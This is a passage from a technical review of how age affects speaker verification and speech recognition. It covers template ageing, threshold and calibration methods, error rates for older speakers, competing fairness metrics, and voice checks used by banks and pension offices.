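The measured loss was only a few hundredths of a point, probably because much of the age information remained in the embeddings. Qin and colleagues (2024) could still sort them into age groups with 72% accuracy, down from 82%. Giving the age terms more weight in training worsened results on the standard lists and barely improved them on the long-gap lists.

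Differences between the voices of old and young people may not match the way one person's voice changes with age. Marmor and colleagues trained a model to predict age from the embeddings of different members of the Israeli parliament, then applied it to recordings of the same member in different years. Its age estimates for that member rose by only one or two years, however much time had passed. A network that learns to ignore differences between generations may therefore discard useful information and still be sensitive to ageing. This matters less for diarization, because speakers don't age noticeably during a conversation.

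Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, did not use age labels. They added a small module that smooths fine detail in the input, and trained on additional synthetic copies of the recordings, assuming that these copies preserve identity better than age. In a test on eight children recorded every year from grade 1 to grade 4, the average EER was 19% lower than the baseline at a one-year gap but only 6% lower at three years. The synthetic copies also raised the EER on same-year recordings in most age groups. Growth changes a child's voice much faster than ageing changes an adult's, so the result is weak evidence about older voices.

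### Thresholds for each age group

A group can have a high false rejection rate simply because the common threshold suits another group. Jain and Wang (2021), in *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive Thresholding*, choose a target false acceptance rate and then find the threshold that produces it in each group. When someone calls, the system looks up their group, for example in a bank's customer records, and applies that group's threshold. If there are no records, a small extra network can guess the group from the embedding, though the researchers built such a network only for sex.

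Researchers tested age-specific thresholds on 100 schoolchildren, using a network that had not been trained on children's speech. They aimed for a false acceptance rate of 10%.

| School grades | Threshold needed | False rejections at own threshold | False rejections at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
| 6–7 | 0.38 | 38% | 75% |
| 8–10 | 0.23 | 8% | 83% |

A single threshold strict enough for the youngest children would have rejected most genuine attempts by the oldest. Among adults the differences were smaller. For a false acceptance rate of 1%, men needed a threshold of 0.30 and women 0.34. Using 0.34 for everyone raised the false rejection rate for men from 1.3% to 2.3%. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the difference.

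Jain and Wang left adult age groups to future work. The only hint comes from the Alzheimer's trial, where the EER thresholds for people under and over 70 differed by 0.01. This suggests that separate thresholds would help little, at least for those two groups.

Separate thresholds only trade one kind of error for the other, because they do not make voices easier to tell apart. A bank that lowered the threshold for older customers to reject fewer of them would also make their accounts the easiest to break into. Jain and Wang's method avoids this by holding false acceptances constant, so it can reduce false rejections only for groups whose threshold was stricter than necessary.

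### Allowing for the time since enrolment

Because genuine scores fall steadily as a template ages, a system that stores the enrolment date can correct for the decline. Conventional calibration converts a score $s$ into $a + bs$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen so that the result measures the strength of the evidence. Kelly and Hansen added the elapsed time $t$, which in the simplest form gives $a + bs + ct$. This improved both accuracy and calibration on the MARP recordings. Kelly and colleagues had earlier trained a second classifier on the score, ageing information and measures of recording quality, and it performed significantly better than the baseline system.

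Morrison and Kelly (2019), in *A statistical procedure to adjust for time-interval mismatch in forensic voice comparison*, worked out how much to allow for the time gap in a Canadian criminal case. The known speaker was recorded six years apart from a call to a police call centre. The comparison data came from just over 100 other men, each recorded only hours or days apart, so their genuine (same-speaker) scores were too high for a six-year gap.

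The researchers used the MARP recordings of 46 men to measure how the distance $d_t$ between the mean genuine and mean impostor scores shrinks with the number of months $t$ between recordings:

$$d_t = e^{a+bt}, \qquad a = 4.67, \quad b = -0.00539$$

At this rate, the distance halves about every eleven years. To convert scores from a short gap $t_0$ to a long gap $t_1$, they lower each genuine score by the fraction

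$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{d_{t_1}}{d_{t_0}}$$

of the distance between the two means. For six years the paper gives 30.9%, although the rounded coefficients above produce 32%. The calibration is then fitted to the lowered scores. The score from the case itself stays as it is, because it already reflects the six years.

The method was tested on gaps of 2 and 102 months. The measure is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information.

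| Scores used for calibration | Scores used for the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months apart | 2 months apart | 0.089 |
| 2 months apart | 102 months apart | 0.797 |
| 102 months apart | 102 months apart | 0.337 |
| 2 months apart, lowered | 2 months apart, lowered | 0.322 |

Ignoring the time gap between recordings made the system's output nearly worthless, while lowering the short-gap scores closely predicted the true long-gap performance. This result comes from one older kind of system, tested on high-quality recordings of men, only 15 of whom had recordings 102 months apart. Morrison and Kelly advise re-estimating the decline for each new system.

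Calibration cannot restore the separation that ageing has removed, as the difference between 0.089 and 0.337 shows. In the year-long Mandarin test by Zhang and colleagues, false rejections rose by about 26 points at a fixed threshold. In the simple score model, lowering the threshold until false acceptances returned to their starting rate would have recovered only five or six of those points.

### Updating the stored voice

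Replacing the old template addresses template ageing more directly. A customer can enrol again, or the system can update the template with each call it accepts. In their 2024 study, Qin and colleagues tested automatic updating on 58 people from SMIIP-TV, the 90-day set of phone recordings. Their simpler method updates the template whenever a new recording scores above a threshold $\beta$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{test}}$$

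Here $z_{\text{old}}$ is the stored embedding, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the embedding of the new recording, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new recording. In a test with random gaps of 1 to 20 days between recording days, the best settings were $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.51$. A second method uses reinforcement learning to train a network to decide whether to update the stored embedding and by how much. The network is rewarded for correct decisions and for how closely the updated embedding matches the speaker's next recording and their average over the 90 days.

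Both methods had lower EERs than a fixed template, and the learned method did best in most scenarios. It adapted in less than 10 days, while the simple method needed 10 to 30 days when $\alpha$ was small. With frequent recordings every day, the two did about equally well. Bank customers may call only a few times a year, and the study did not test gaps that long.

Updating may mix an impostor's voice into the template. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.2, all embeddings have the same length, and an impostor's recording scores 0.52, just above the updating threshold. After one update, the same recording scores 0.67. After three, it scores 0.87, and the original template makes up only about half of the current one. A single false acceptance thus makes the next one easier, and the system may eventually reject the owner.

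Qin and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate in this way. Their simple method requires a minimum score for updating, but their learned method has no such limit, and they consider it riskier. A higher minimum keeps out more impostors, but it also excludes the genuine recordings that differ most from the template, which would help it follow a changing voice. People whose voices vary most would get the fewest updates. Enrolling again after an independent identity check avoids this problem but takes the customer some effort.

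### Tests on people over 65

Few of these tests included people over 65, and only one measured a benefit for them.

| Method | Study | Voices in the test | Result for people over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Fenu and colleagues | 50 people over 40 and 50 under 40 per language | none reported |
| Networks for each group | Shen and colleagues | celebrities, grouped by sex | none reported |
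| Child and adult networks | Zheng and colleagues | children and celebrities | none reported |
| Age removed, for diarization | Xu, Mak and colleagues | participants aged 72–100 with younger assessors | DER fell from 7.85% to 4.92% |
| Age removed, for verification | Qin and colleagues (2022) | celebrities, mostly aged 20–70 by estimate | none reported |
| Age-dependent thresholds | Jain and Wang | schoolchildren | not tested |
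| Calibration for elapsed time | Morrison and Kelly | 46 men, 11 of them over 50 at the start | none reported |
| Template updating | Qin and colleagues (2024) | mostly students and their families | none reported |

The long-term database Kelly and colleagues used for their combined classifier probably includes people over 65, but the published summary gives no separate result for them.

Template updating and calibration for elapsed time would be the easiest methods to test next, because both work with an existing network and need only dated recordings, such as those in VoxKnesset. Balanced training and separate networks would require many more older speakers than SeniorTalk includes.

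## Age gaps in speech recognition

Researchers have tested speech recognition, which turns speech into text, on older people more often than they have tested speaker recognition. Speech recognition is a useful comparison because it works on the same voices but should produce the same text whoever is speaking, so it has to disregard the differences between people that speaker recognition depends on.

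The usual measure of its errors is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in a human transcript. If someone says "I took my pills this morning" and the system writes "I took pills this warning", it has left out one of six words and replaced another, so the WER is 33%. The system can add any number of words, so the WER can exceed 100%. For Chinese, which does not separate words with spaces, researchers count characters instead and report a character error rate (CER). The two rates are not comparable.

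### Errors by age and sex in WildElder

The most detailed figures by age among older speakers come from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WildElder*, a collection of 33.7 hours of Mandarin speech from 619 online videos. They fine-tuned a recogniser, already trained on a large Chinese collection, on most of the new recordings. Its character error rate (CER) on the remaining speakers fell from 16.4% to 13.5%. The table breaks down the 13.5% figure by age.

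| Age | Test sentences | Characters per sentence | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 22.8 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.4 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 21.7 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 12.4 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 8.5 | 24.4% |

Pooling the groups gives a character error rate of 13.3% for people under 85 and 20.7% for people over 85. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to vocal changes and less clear speech in the oldest people. But the over-85s supplied only 160 sentences, which contain less than 4% of the characters in the test, and the paper does not report how many people spoke them.

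Sentence length explains the pattern about as well as age does. The error rate was lowest in the two groups with the longest sentences and highest in the group with the shortest, which also explains the odd result that people aged 75 to 80 did worse than people aged 80 to 85. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to work out an unclear one, and in a sentence of eight characters it has few other words to use. Very old people may speak in shorter sentences because of their age, or the videos may show them giving brief answers to relatives.

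The ages are also estimates, which annotators based on video titles, channel profiles, and how the speakers looked and sounded. They may therefore have put people with weak voices in older groups, which would exaggerate the link between age and errors.

The gap between the sexes was almost as large and was measured on far more speech. The CER was 10.4% for women and 16.9% for men, with over a thousand sentences each. Wang and colleagues suggest that older men's voices vary more. They had no younger speakers for comparison, so the gap may have nothing to do with old age. Findings from other studies also differ on which sex recognisers transcribe better.

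### Fine-tuning on older speakers

Chen and colleagues tested two families of recognisers, Whisper and Paraformer, on SeniorTalk, their dataset of conversations between people aged 75 to 85. Whisper also served as an encoder in the diarization experiments. Paraformer was trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese speech with varied accents, ages and speaking styles.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | CER before fine-tuning | CER after fine-tuning |
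|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, smallest | 39 | 92.2% | 58.8% |
| Whisper, small | 244 | 55.8% | 28.7% |
| Whisper, medium | 769 | 60.5% | 25.8% |
| Whisper, largest | 1,550 | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| Paraformer | 232 | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the largest Whisper model's errors, but the model still made more errors than Paraformer did without fine-tuning. Paraformer has about a seventh as many parameters, so size does not explain its advantage. Fine-tuning lowered Paraformer's CER by only half a point, which suggests that the 60,000 hours it was trained on already covered most of what it could learn from SeniorTalk.

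Whisper's error rate before fine-tuning is a poor measure of how well it recognises older voices in general. The medium model had a character error rate (CER) of 60.5% on SeniorTalk but 23.4% on WildElder, whose speakers are mostly between 70 and 85. The corpora differ in how people spoke and how the researchers selected the recordings. When Chen and colleagues trained a recogniser from scratch on SeniorTalk alone, its CER was 20.7% for speech without a regional accent, 33.0% for a light accent and 64.3% for a heavy accent, although all the speakers were of similar age.

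A Dutch study shows that the gains from fine-tuning may not transfer to new recordings. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned the model on a Dutch corpus that includes native older speakers, which lowered the word error rate for that group by 65% in relative terms. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested the fine-tuned model on ten geriatric clinic patients aged 65 or over, who each talked to a health chatbot for five to ten minutes, and on 200 Common Voice recordings of volunteers aged 60 or over.

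| Model | WER, patients and chatbot | WER, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, unchanged | 6% | 3% |
| Whisper large-v2, unchanged | 10% | 4% |
| Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers | 14% | 7% |

The fine-tuned model made more than twice as many errors as the best unchanged model on both sets. It had probably learned the recording conditions and transcription habits of its corpus along with the voices. The diarization systems fine-tuned on SeniorTalk may have done the same.

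The patients' recordings total only 11 minutes of speech. The researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of Whisper large-v3, which favours that model wherever a passage was ambiguous. This bias cannot explain the Common Voice result, because volunteers there read from a known text.

The best model showed no sign of an age gap on Common Voice. Its WER for the older volunteers was 4% under the strictest scoring, the same as others had reported for Dutch volunteers of all ages. But in the chatbot conversations, several models occasionally invented text. The fine-tuned model transcribed the single word "goedemiddag" (good afternoon) as four unrelated words, "poet hem in oranje", a WER of 400%. A chatbot that asks patients about pain or frailty could act on such invented text.

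### Older and younger speakers in the same recordings

A fair test needs younger people recorded in the same way as the older ones. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) came close in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, with the corpus that Shekoufandeh and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. It includes 68 native Dutch speakers over 65 and 63 native speakers aged 12 to 18, who all read aloud and talked to a machine. The researchers trained one recogniser from scratch on about 430 hours of speech by Dutch adults and fine-tuned a small Whisper model on the same recordings. The table gives the word error rates.

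| Recogniser | Reading: teenagers | Reading: over 65 | To a machine: teenagers | To a machine: over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 21.5% | 27.7% | 38.6% | 40.9% |
| Trained from scratch, with altered copies of the data | 18.4% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 37.2% |
| Whisper, unchanged | 25.5% | 34.1% | 40.6% | 50.9% |
| Whisper, fine-tuned on adults | 22.4% | 28.2% | 37.6% | 43.9% |

Every recogniser made more errors on older people's speech than on teenagers', by 6 to 9 percentage points when they were reading and 2 to 11 points when they were talking to a machine. The gap persisted across four kinds of training, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one system. The corpus has no middle-aged native speakers. The study's adults aged 18 to 65 had a word error rate as low as 6.9% when reading, but they were reading broadcast news and came from the corpus that supplied the training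 data.

The number of speakers limits such comparisons. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number $n$ needed in each group:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap the study aims to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error rate between speakers. The two $z$ values set how often the study may find a gap that does not exist or miss one that does. With the usual settings, the square of their sum is about 7.8. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, as Herron and colleagues estimate from their own data, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 people per group, and a 5-point gap about 140. Detecting the 7.3-point gap in the second row of the Dutch table would take about 66, roughly the number in the study. More recordings of the same people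 would help little.

Interviews for dementia research record older participants and clinical staff in the same room with the same microphone, so the two groups can be compared within a single recording. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding while Adapting*, fine-tuned Whisper on English interviews of this kind, in which many of the participants had Alzheimer's disease. The word error rate was 20.7% for participants and 12.7% for interviewers on one set of test speakers, and 28.8% and 12.8% on another. However, interviewers ask much the same questions every time, which makes their words easy to predict. The participants' rate differed by eight points between the two sets while the interviewers' barely changed, so the participants differ greatly from one another.

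Illness probably accounts for part of this gap. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper transcribes older people with dementia less accurately, and that quieter speech and higher shimmer (uneven strength of the voice's vibrations) are associated with more errors. In German memory clinics, *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) found average word error rates of 9% to 18%, depending on the task. Error rates were higher for people with cognitive impairment, partly because they gave short, broken answers with long pauses.

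Studies of healthier adults give less consistent results. Kuhn and Kersken (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, cite work in which accuracy was highest at ages 28 to 36 and lowest at 60 to 81. On Dutch Common Voice, *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation* (2024) found that Whisper did best on people in their fifties and worst on teenagers and people in their seventies. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition models* (2026) reports that earlier analyses of a collection of clean voice commands found little difference between adult age groups. The collection's oldest group spans ages 55 to 100, so a problem confined to people over 80 could go unnoticed.

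### Results for current systems

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest broad test. It includes ten hours of older adults' speech in English and ten in Chinese, taken from online videos. The researchers tested 14 recognisers on the English and 16 on the Chinese. The benchmark has no matching set of younger adults, so the table compares the older adults with the closest substitute, the average over its twelve sets of videos on topics such as law, medicine and agriculture, with speakers of any age.

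| System | English, older adults (WER) | English, topic videos (WER) | Chinese, older adults (CER) | Chinese, topic videos (CER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 13.5% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 15.0% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Azure | 15.7% | 8.2% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.7% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 19.7% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 8.8% |

Older adults' error rates were about twice as high in English and two to three times as high in Chinese. The lowest error rates any system reached on older adults were 13.5% in English and 9.1% in Chinese (first two rows). Tu and colleagues conclude that recognisers still handle variation between age groups poorly. Age is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people explaining law or medicine on camera probably speak more clearly, into better microphones, than older people filmed in conversation.

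Other groups fare worse than older adults in the same benchmark. The best system had a word error rate of 23.7% on Scottish English. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) reports that the best recognisers reach about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech in standard tests.

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 8.6% on older people's spontaneous speech. Most of the errors were omitted words, especially hesitations such as "um". Leaving these out would hardly matter to someone reading the transcript, but it might matter to a doctor looking for signs of dementia.

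### Racial disparities since 2020

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates in speech recognition concerns race. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (figures also cited in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, 2024). They attributed the gap mainly to the systems' acoustic models, which they said had been trained on too few Black speakers. Black speakers from Rochester had error rates close to those of white speakers, so race alone did not explain the gap.

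Later work found that targeted data helps narrow such gaps, but general progress has not closed them. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to pick out African American English for fine-tuning, which cut the relative disparity by 38.9%. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English recordings. The gap between the standard accent and the worst-recognised one shrank reliably over time in only two sets. Newer systems were sometimes far worse than older ones on a minority accent but still accurate on mainstream American English.

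Herron and colleagues compared error rates in a collection of voice commands from 593 people. People aged 31 to 45 at first seemed to have the highest error rates of any age group, though nothing about their voices plausibly explains this. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared only people who matched on every other recorded trait, such as sex, ethnicity and first language. Black speakers remained at a disadvantage in this comparison with all three recognisers. The collection includes no old adults, so it cannot show whether a gap in old age would remain after the same matching.

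### Training data, the voice and speaker recognition

The SeniorTalk results are the best evidence that training data matters. Whisper and Paraformer transcribed the same voices, so the 43-point difference between the largest Whisper model and Paraformer before fine-tuning must come from the systems. The results do not show whether Paraformer did better because its training data included older speakers. It was also trained on a great deal of other Chinese speech, and no one has trained two copies of it, with and without the older speakers. Language alone can have a large effect. Deng and colleagues found that the unchanged medium-sized Whisper model had a WER of 28.0% on their English interviews but a CER of 93.6% on similar interviews in Cantonese.

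The voice itself probably also contributes, since the gap in Dutch between teenagers and people over 65 remained after every kind of training, and quieter, less steady voices were associated with more errors. But unsteadiness can help speaker recognition, as Farrús and colleagues found for jitter and shimmer in their telephone study.

The same training method can also have opposite effects on speech recognition and speaker recognition. Patel and colleagues added copies of their recordings at 90% and 110% of the original speed and kept the transcripts unchanged, which taught the recogniser that speed does not affect the words. This reduced errors for older people by about one point. Speaker embedding networks often learn to treat such copies as different people, because engineers label them that way. A method that makes speech recognition more robust to old age therefore may not do the same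 for speaker embeddings.

Embeddings made for speaker recognition also seem to be of little use for transcription. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MOPSA*, gave a fine-tuned Whisper model embeddings of each older speaker, including x-vectors and ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, to help it adjust to the voice. All of them raised the overall error rate in both English and Cantonese. A method that learned its own description of each speaker lowered the rate by 0.9 points in English and 1.5 in Cantonese.

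A speech recogniser can infer a slurred word from the rest of the sentence, whereas a verification system has only the sound of the voice. But dialect words, unfinished sentences and searching for a word all raise the WER without making a person harder to identify. A seven-point gap in WER therefore does not show whether there is a gap in EER, or how large it would be. Speech recognition also has no equivalent of template ageing, because it does not compare speech with an earlier recording of the same person.

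The practical lesson about data is also hard to apply to speaker recognition. Speech recognisers can be trained on any speech with a transcript, whereas training speaker embeddings requires recordings labelled by person, preferably several of each person from different days. Whisper was trained on about 280 times as many hours of speech as the larger part of VoxCeleb contains. Collecting labelled recordings of thousands of people over 75 would be much harder than collecting transcribed speech from them.

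## Unequal error rates and the people who bear them

The equal error rate (EER) that a study reports for older people is calculated at a threshold chosen for older people alone. A bank or pension office normally sets one threshold for everybody, so older callers face different error rates from the one reported.

### One threshold for two groups

The simple score model shows how much this matters. Let group A be the people in its starting row, with an EER of 1.1%. Let group B be those in its last row, whose genuine scores are lower and more spread out and whose impostor scores are higher. Their EER is 4.1%. If a service uses group A's EER threshold of 0.352 for both groups, the error rates for group B are

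$$P_{\text{miss}} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.352-0.60}{0.16}\right) = 6.1\%, \qquad P_{\text{fa}} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.13-0.352}{0.11}\right) = 2.2\%$$

The system rejects genuine speakers from group B 5.5 times as often as those from group A, although group B's equal error rate (EER) is only 3.7 times as high. It also accepts twice as many impostors on group B's accounts. Group B's EER of 4.1% applies only at a threshold of 0.322, which the service does not use.

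A service that worries more about fraud might raise the threshold to 0.44.

| Error and threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections at 0.352 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| False rejections at 0.44 | 5.3% | 15.9% | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| False acceptances at 0.352 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| False acceptances at 0.44 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.14 | 2.4 |

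The stricter threshold doubles the difference in false rejections between the groups but nearly halves the ratio, so whether it made the service less fair depends on which measure is used. These scores are invented, and the gap is wider than in most comparisons of older and younger speakers. A real gap of half a point would produce the same disagreement between the measures on a smaller scale.

### Fairness measures and where they conflict

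Most fairness measures for speaker verification start from equalised odds, a definition from machine learning. It requires the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate to be the same for every group at the threshold in use. Toussaint and Ding (2021), in *SVEva Fair*, an open-source evaluation tool, put a number on departures from it by comparing detection costs:

$$R_g = \frac{C_g(\theta_{\min})}{C_{\text{all}}(\theta_{\min})}$$

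Here $C_g$ is the detection cost for group $g$, $C_{\text{all}}$ is the cost for all speakers together, and $\theta_{\min}$ is the threshold that minimises $C_{\text{all}}$. A ratio above 1 means the system performs worse for the group than for speakers overall. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022), a larger study by the same two researchers, uses this ratio again.

One study tested a ResNet on VoxCeleb recordings from 18 groups defined by sex and nationality, but not by age. The table shows four of the groups, with error rates calculated from the published ratios and costs.

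| Group | Speakers | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,190 | 0.27% | 10.4% | 1.00 |
| US men | 431 | 0.11% | 10.9% | 0.84 |
| British women | 88 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.46 |
| Norwegian women | 7 | 0.07% | 21% | 1.47 |
| Indian women | 11 | 1.4% | 14% | 2.58 |

British and Norwegian women have almost the same cost ratio for opposite reasons. The system accepts impostors as British women at about three times the overall rate, and wrongly rejects Norwegian women at twice the overall rate. Hutiri and Ding call false acceptances a security risk and false rejections a risk of exclusion, but a bank cannot tell from the ratio alone which problem it has. The sample also includes only seven Norwegian women, far too few to generalise from.

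Both papers report that Indian women's false acceptance rate is 13 times the average, but the published figures contradict this. US men have an error ratio of exactly 1 for both kinds of error. If the ratios compared each group with everyone, US men's detection cost would equal the overall cost, but it is 16% lower. The other groups' costs fit almost perfectly if the ratios compare each group with US men. On that reading, Indian women's rate is 13 times that of US men and about five times the overall rate, which is still a large disparity.

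*SVEva Fair* also computes a fairness index by summing $R_g - 1$ over all disadvantaged groups, where 0 is best. The published values for two networks, 16.06 and 16.14, leave out the subtraction of 1 for each group; the correct values are 6.06 and 6.14. The index gives a group of five Italian women the same weight as a group of 368 American women. It also grows with the number of groups, so it can be used to compare networks on the same test but not across tests.

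A second ratio is more useful for the question of age. It divides a group's cost at its own best threshold by its cost at the shared one, so it cannot exceed 1. The ratio was 0.76 for British women, so using their own best threshold would cut their cost by about a quarter. It was 0.99 for Norwegian men, whose cost was 2.6 times the overall figure. Their own threshold would have cut that cost by only about 1%, so the shared threshold caused little of it.

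Studies using different error measures have already reached contradictory findings. *As Biased as You Measure* (Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that used the same training and test data. One found that systems did worse for women and for people from outside the US, while the other found that they did better for women and for British speakers than for American speakers. In the paper's own test, Indian men had a lower equal error rate than average but a minimum detection cost 57% higher than average.

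They also compared two summary measures. The fairness discrepancy rate (FDR) uses differences:

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \left(\alpha\,\max\Delta P_{\text{fa}} + (1-\alpha)\,\max\Delta P_{\text{miss}}\right)$$

where $\max\Delta$ is the largest difference between any two groups and $\alpha$ is the weight given to false acceptances. A value of 1 means no measured bias. The normalised reliability bias (NRB) uses ratios:

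$$\text{NRB} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|\ln\frac{b_g}{b_{\text{avg}}}\right|$$

where $b_g$ is an error rate of group $g$, $b_{\text{avg}}$ the average rate and $G$ the number of groups. Here 0 means no bias. For groups A and B, raising the threshold from 0.352 to 0.44 lowers the FDR from 0.970 to 0.947 with equal weights, so the service looks less fair. The NRB for false rejections falls from 0.86 to 0.55, so the service looks fairer.

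Hutiri and colleagues prefer ratios for a practical reason. They set a system to accept one impostor in 1,000 on average. Its FDR was about 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, but its NRB was about 0.65 because the false acceptance rate for Indian men was one in 200. An attacker who tries once a minute would need about 17 hours to get into the average device and about three and a half hours to get into an Indian man's. This assumes independent attempts and a device that never locks, and few banks would allow 200 tries. With three tries, the attacker's chance is 0.3% on the average device and 1.5% on an Indian man's, still a factor of five.

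Their argument is strong for false acceptances, where the ratio measures how much easier an attack becomes. It is weaker for false rejections, because the number of extra people a service turns away depends on the difference between the groups' error rates. A ratio of 3 can mean two more rejections in 100,000 calls or ten more in 100. Publishing both error rates for each group, at the threshold in use, would let readers calculate both the ratio and the difference.

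The international standard, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC 19795-10, 2024), lets testers express a gap between groups as either a difference or a ratio. If one group's false rejection rate is 10% and another's is 20%, the gap is ten percentage points or a factor of two. For more than two groups, the standard offers the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean, or the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. Testers must state in advance which groups they will compare, how large an effect they are looking for and how they will collect the demographic data. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. ISO's catalogue has listed it as due for revision since January 2025.

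It recommends that testers not infer a person's group from the biometric sample itself, because whatever distorts the sample may then affect both the label and the score. WildElder's annotators inferred age this way for its Mandarin recordings, basing their estimates partly on how people sounded.

### Why ratios of gaps are unstable

A ratio of two gaps in error rate, which researchers sometimes use to test whether noise "amplifies" bias, is unstable, whereas a ratio of two groups' error rates is usually stable. In their InterBias-SV benchmark, Kamel and colleagues measured the EERs of women and men from Common Voice separately, on clean speech and with three kinds of noise at three levels. The gap is the absolute difference between the women's and men's EERs, averaged over 12 networks.

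| Condition | EER, women | EER, men | Mean absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 11.0% | 11.7% | 0.9 |
| Steady (Gaussian) noise, loudest level | 15.9% | 18.0% | 2.2 |
| Environmental noise, loudest level | 20.1% | 20.0% | 1.3 |
| Background talkers, quietest level | 16.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 |
| Background talkers, middle level | 27.0% | 23.6% | 4.9 |
| Background talkers, loudest level | 34.7% | 34.4% | 2.8 |

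On clean speech, nine of the networks had a higher EER for men and three had a higher EER for women. With background talkers, women had the higher average EER at all three noise levels. The gap did not grow steadily with noise level in any of the three kinds of noise, so the benchmark does not show that either sex is consistently worse off.

Dividing each noisy gap by the clean one is misleading because a large clean gap tends to produce small ratios, which make an already unequal system look better than it is. WavLM-Large, a general speech model, had a clean gap of only 0.04 points, and its ratios ranged from −157.6 to +193.7. WavLM-Base+, another general speech model, had the largest clean gap, at 3.5 points, and its ratios stayed between −1.7 and +1.5.

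Chance probably also explains much of the growth in the gap between the sexes under noise. Each group had 5,000 trials on clean speech but only 555 under noise. If the trials were independent and the two sexes equally easy to verify, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.5 points on clean speech and 1.7 points under noise. Eight of the nine noisy conditions had gaps between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Only the 4.9-point gap with background talkers at the middle noise level clearly stands out, and even there the type of noise is uncertain, because the released code draws "crosstalk" and "environmental" noise from the same folder of files.

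This benchmark showed a gap between young and older speakers on Common Voice but almost none on VoxCeleb, so any estimate of how many times larger the age gap is over telephone lines would depend almost entirely on which dataset was used as the baseline.

### Banks, pensions and benefit offices

Voice checks reach many older people because they replace a journey or a password. At Banco Santander Mexico, callers say "my voice is my password" within a longer phrase, and the vendor counted 1.7 million enrolled customers, according to Biometric Update's *Nuance deploys voice biometrics for customer authentication at Banco Santander Mexico*. A false acceptance can cost a bank customer their savings, while a false rejection typically means a few minutes of security questions, or a trip to a branch if they have forgotten the answers.

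Benchmarks use strangers as impostors, but an older person's account is often most exposed to people who know them. A daughter or live-in carer may have access to the person's telephone and customer number, and may have a similar accent. Toussaint and Ding note that people who live together often share a sex and an accent, such as a mother who sounds like her teenage daughter. They therefore tested with impostors of the same sex and nationality as the speaker, which raised the error rates. Similarity between relatives' voices could raise them further.

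Pension offices use speaker verification for "proof of life", a regular check that the person receiving a pension has not died. In Mexico, pensioners traditionally had to travel to a bank branch twice a year, according to Spain-US Chamber of Commerce's *Veridas* (2025), a promotional text about the Spanish company that makes BBVA Mexico's system. The bank has offered a telephone check since June 2021, and more than 147,000 people have used it. Pensiones Banorte has run a similar service since 2014. Its vendor, Nuance, says government rules require pensioners to prove their identity before the firm pays their benefits.

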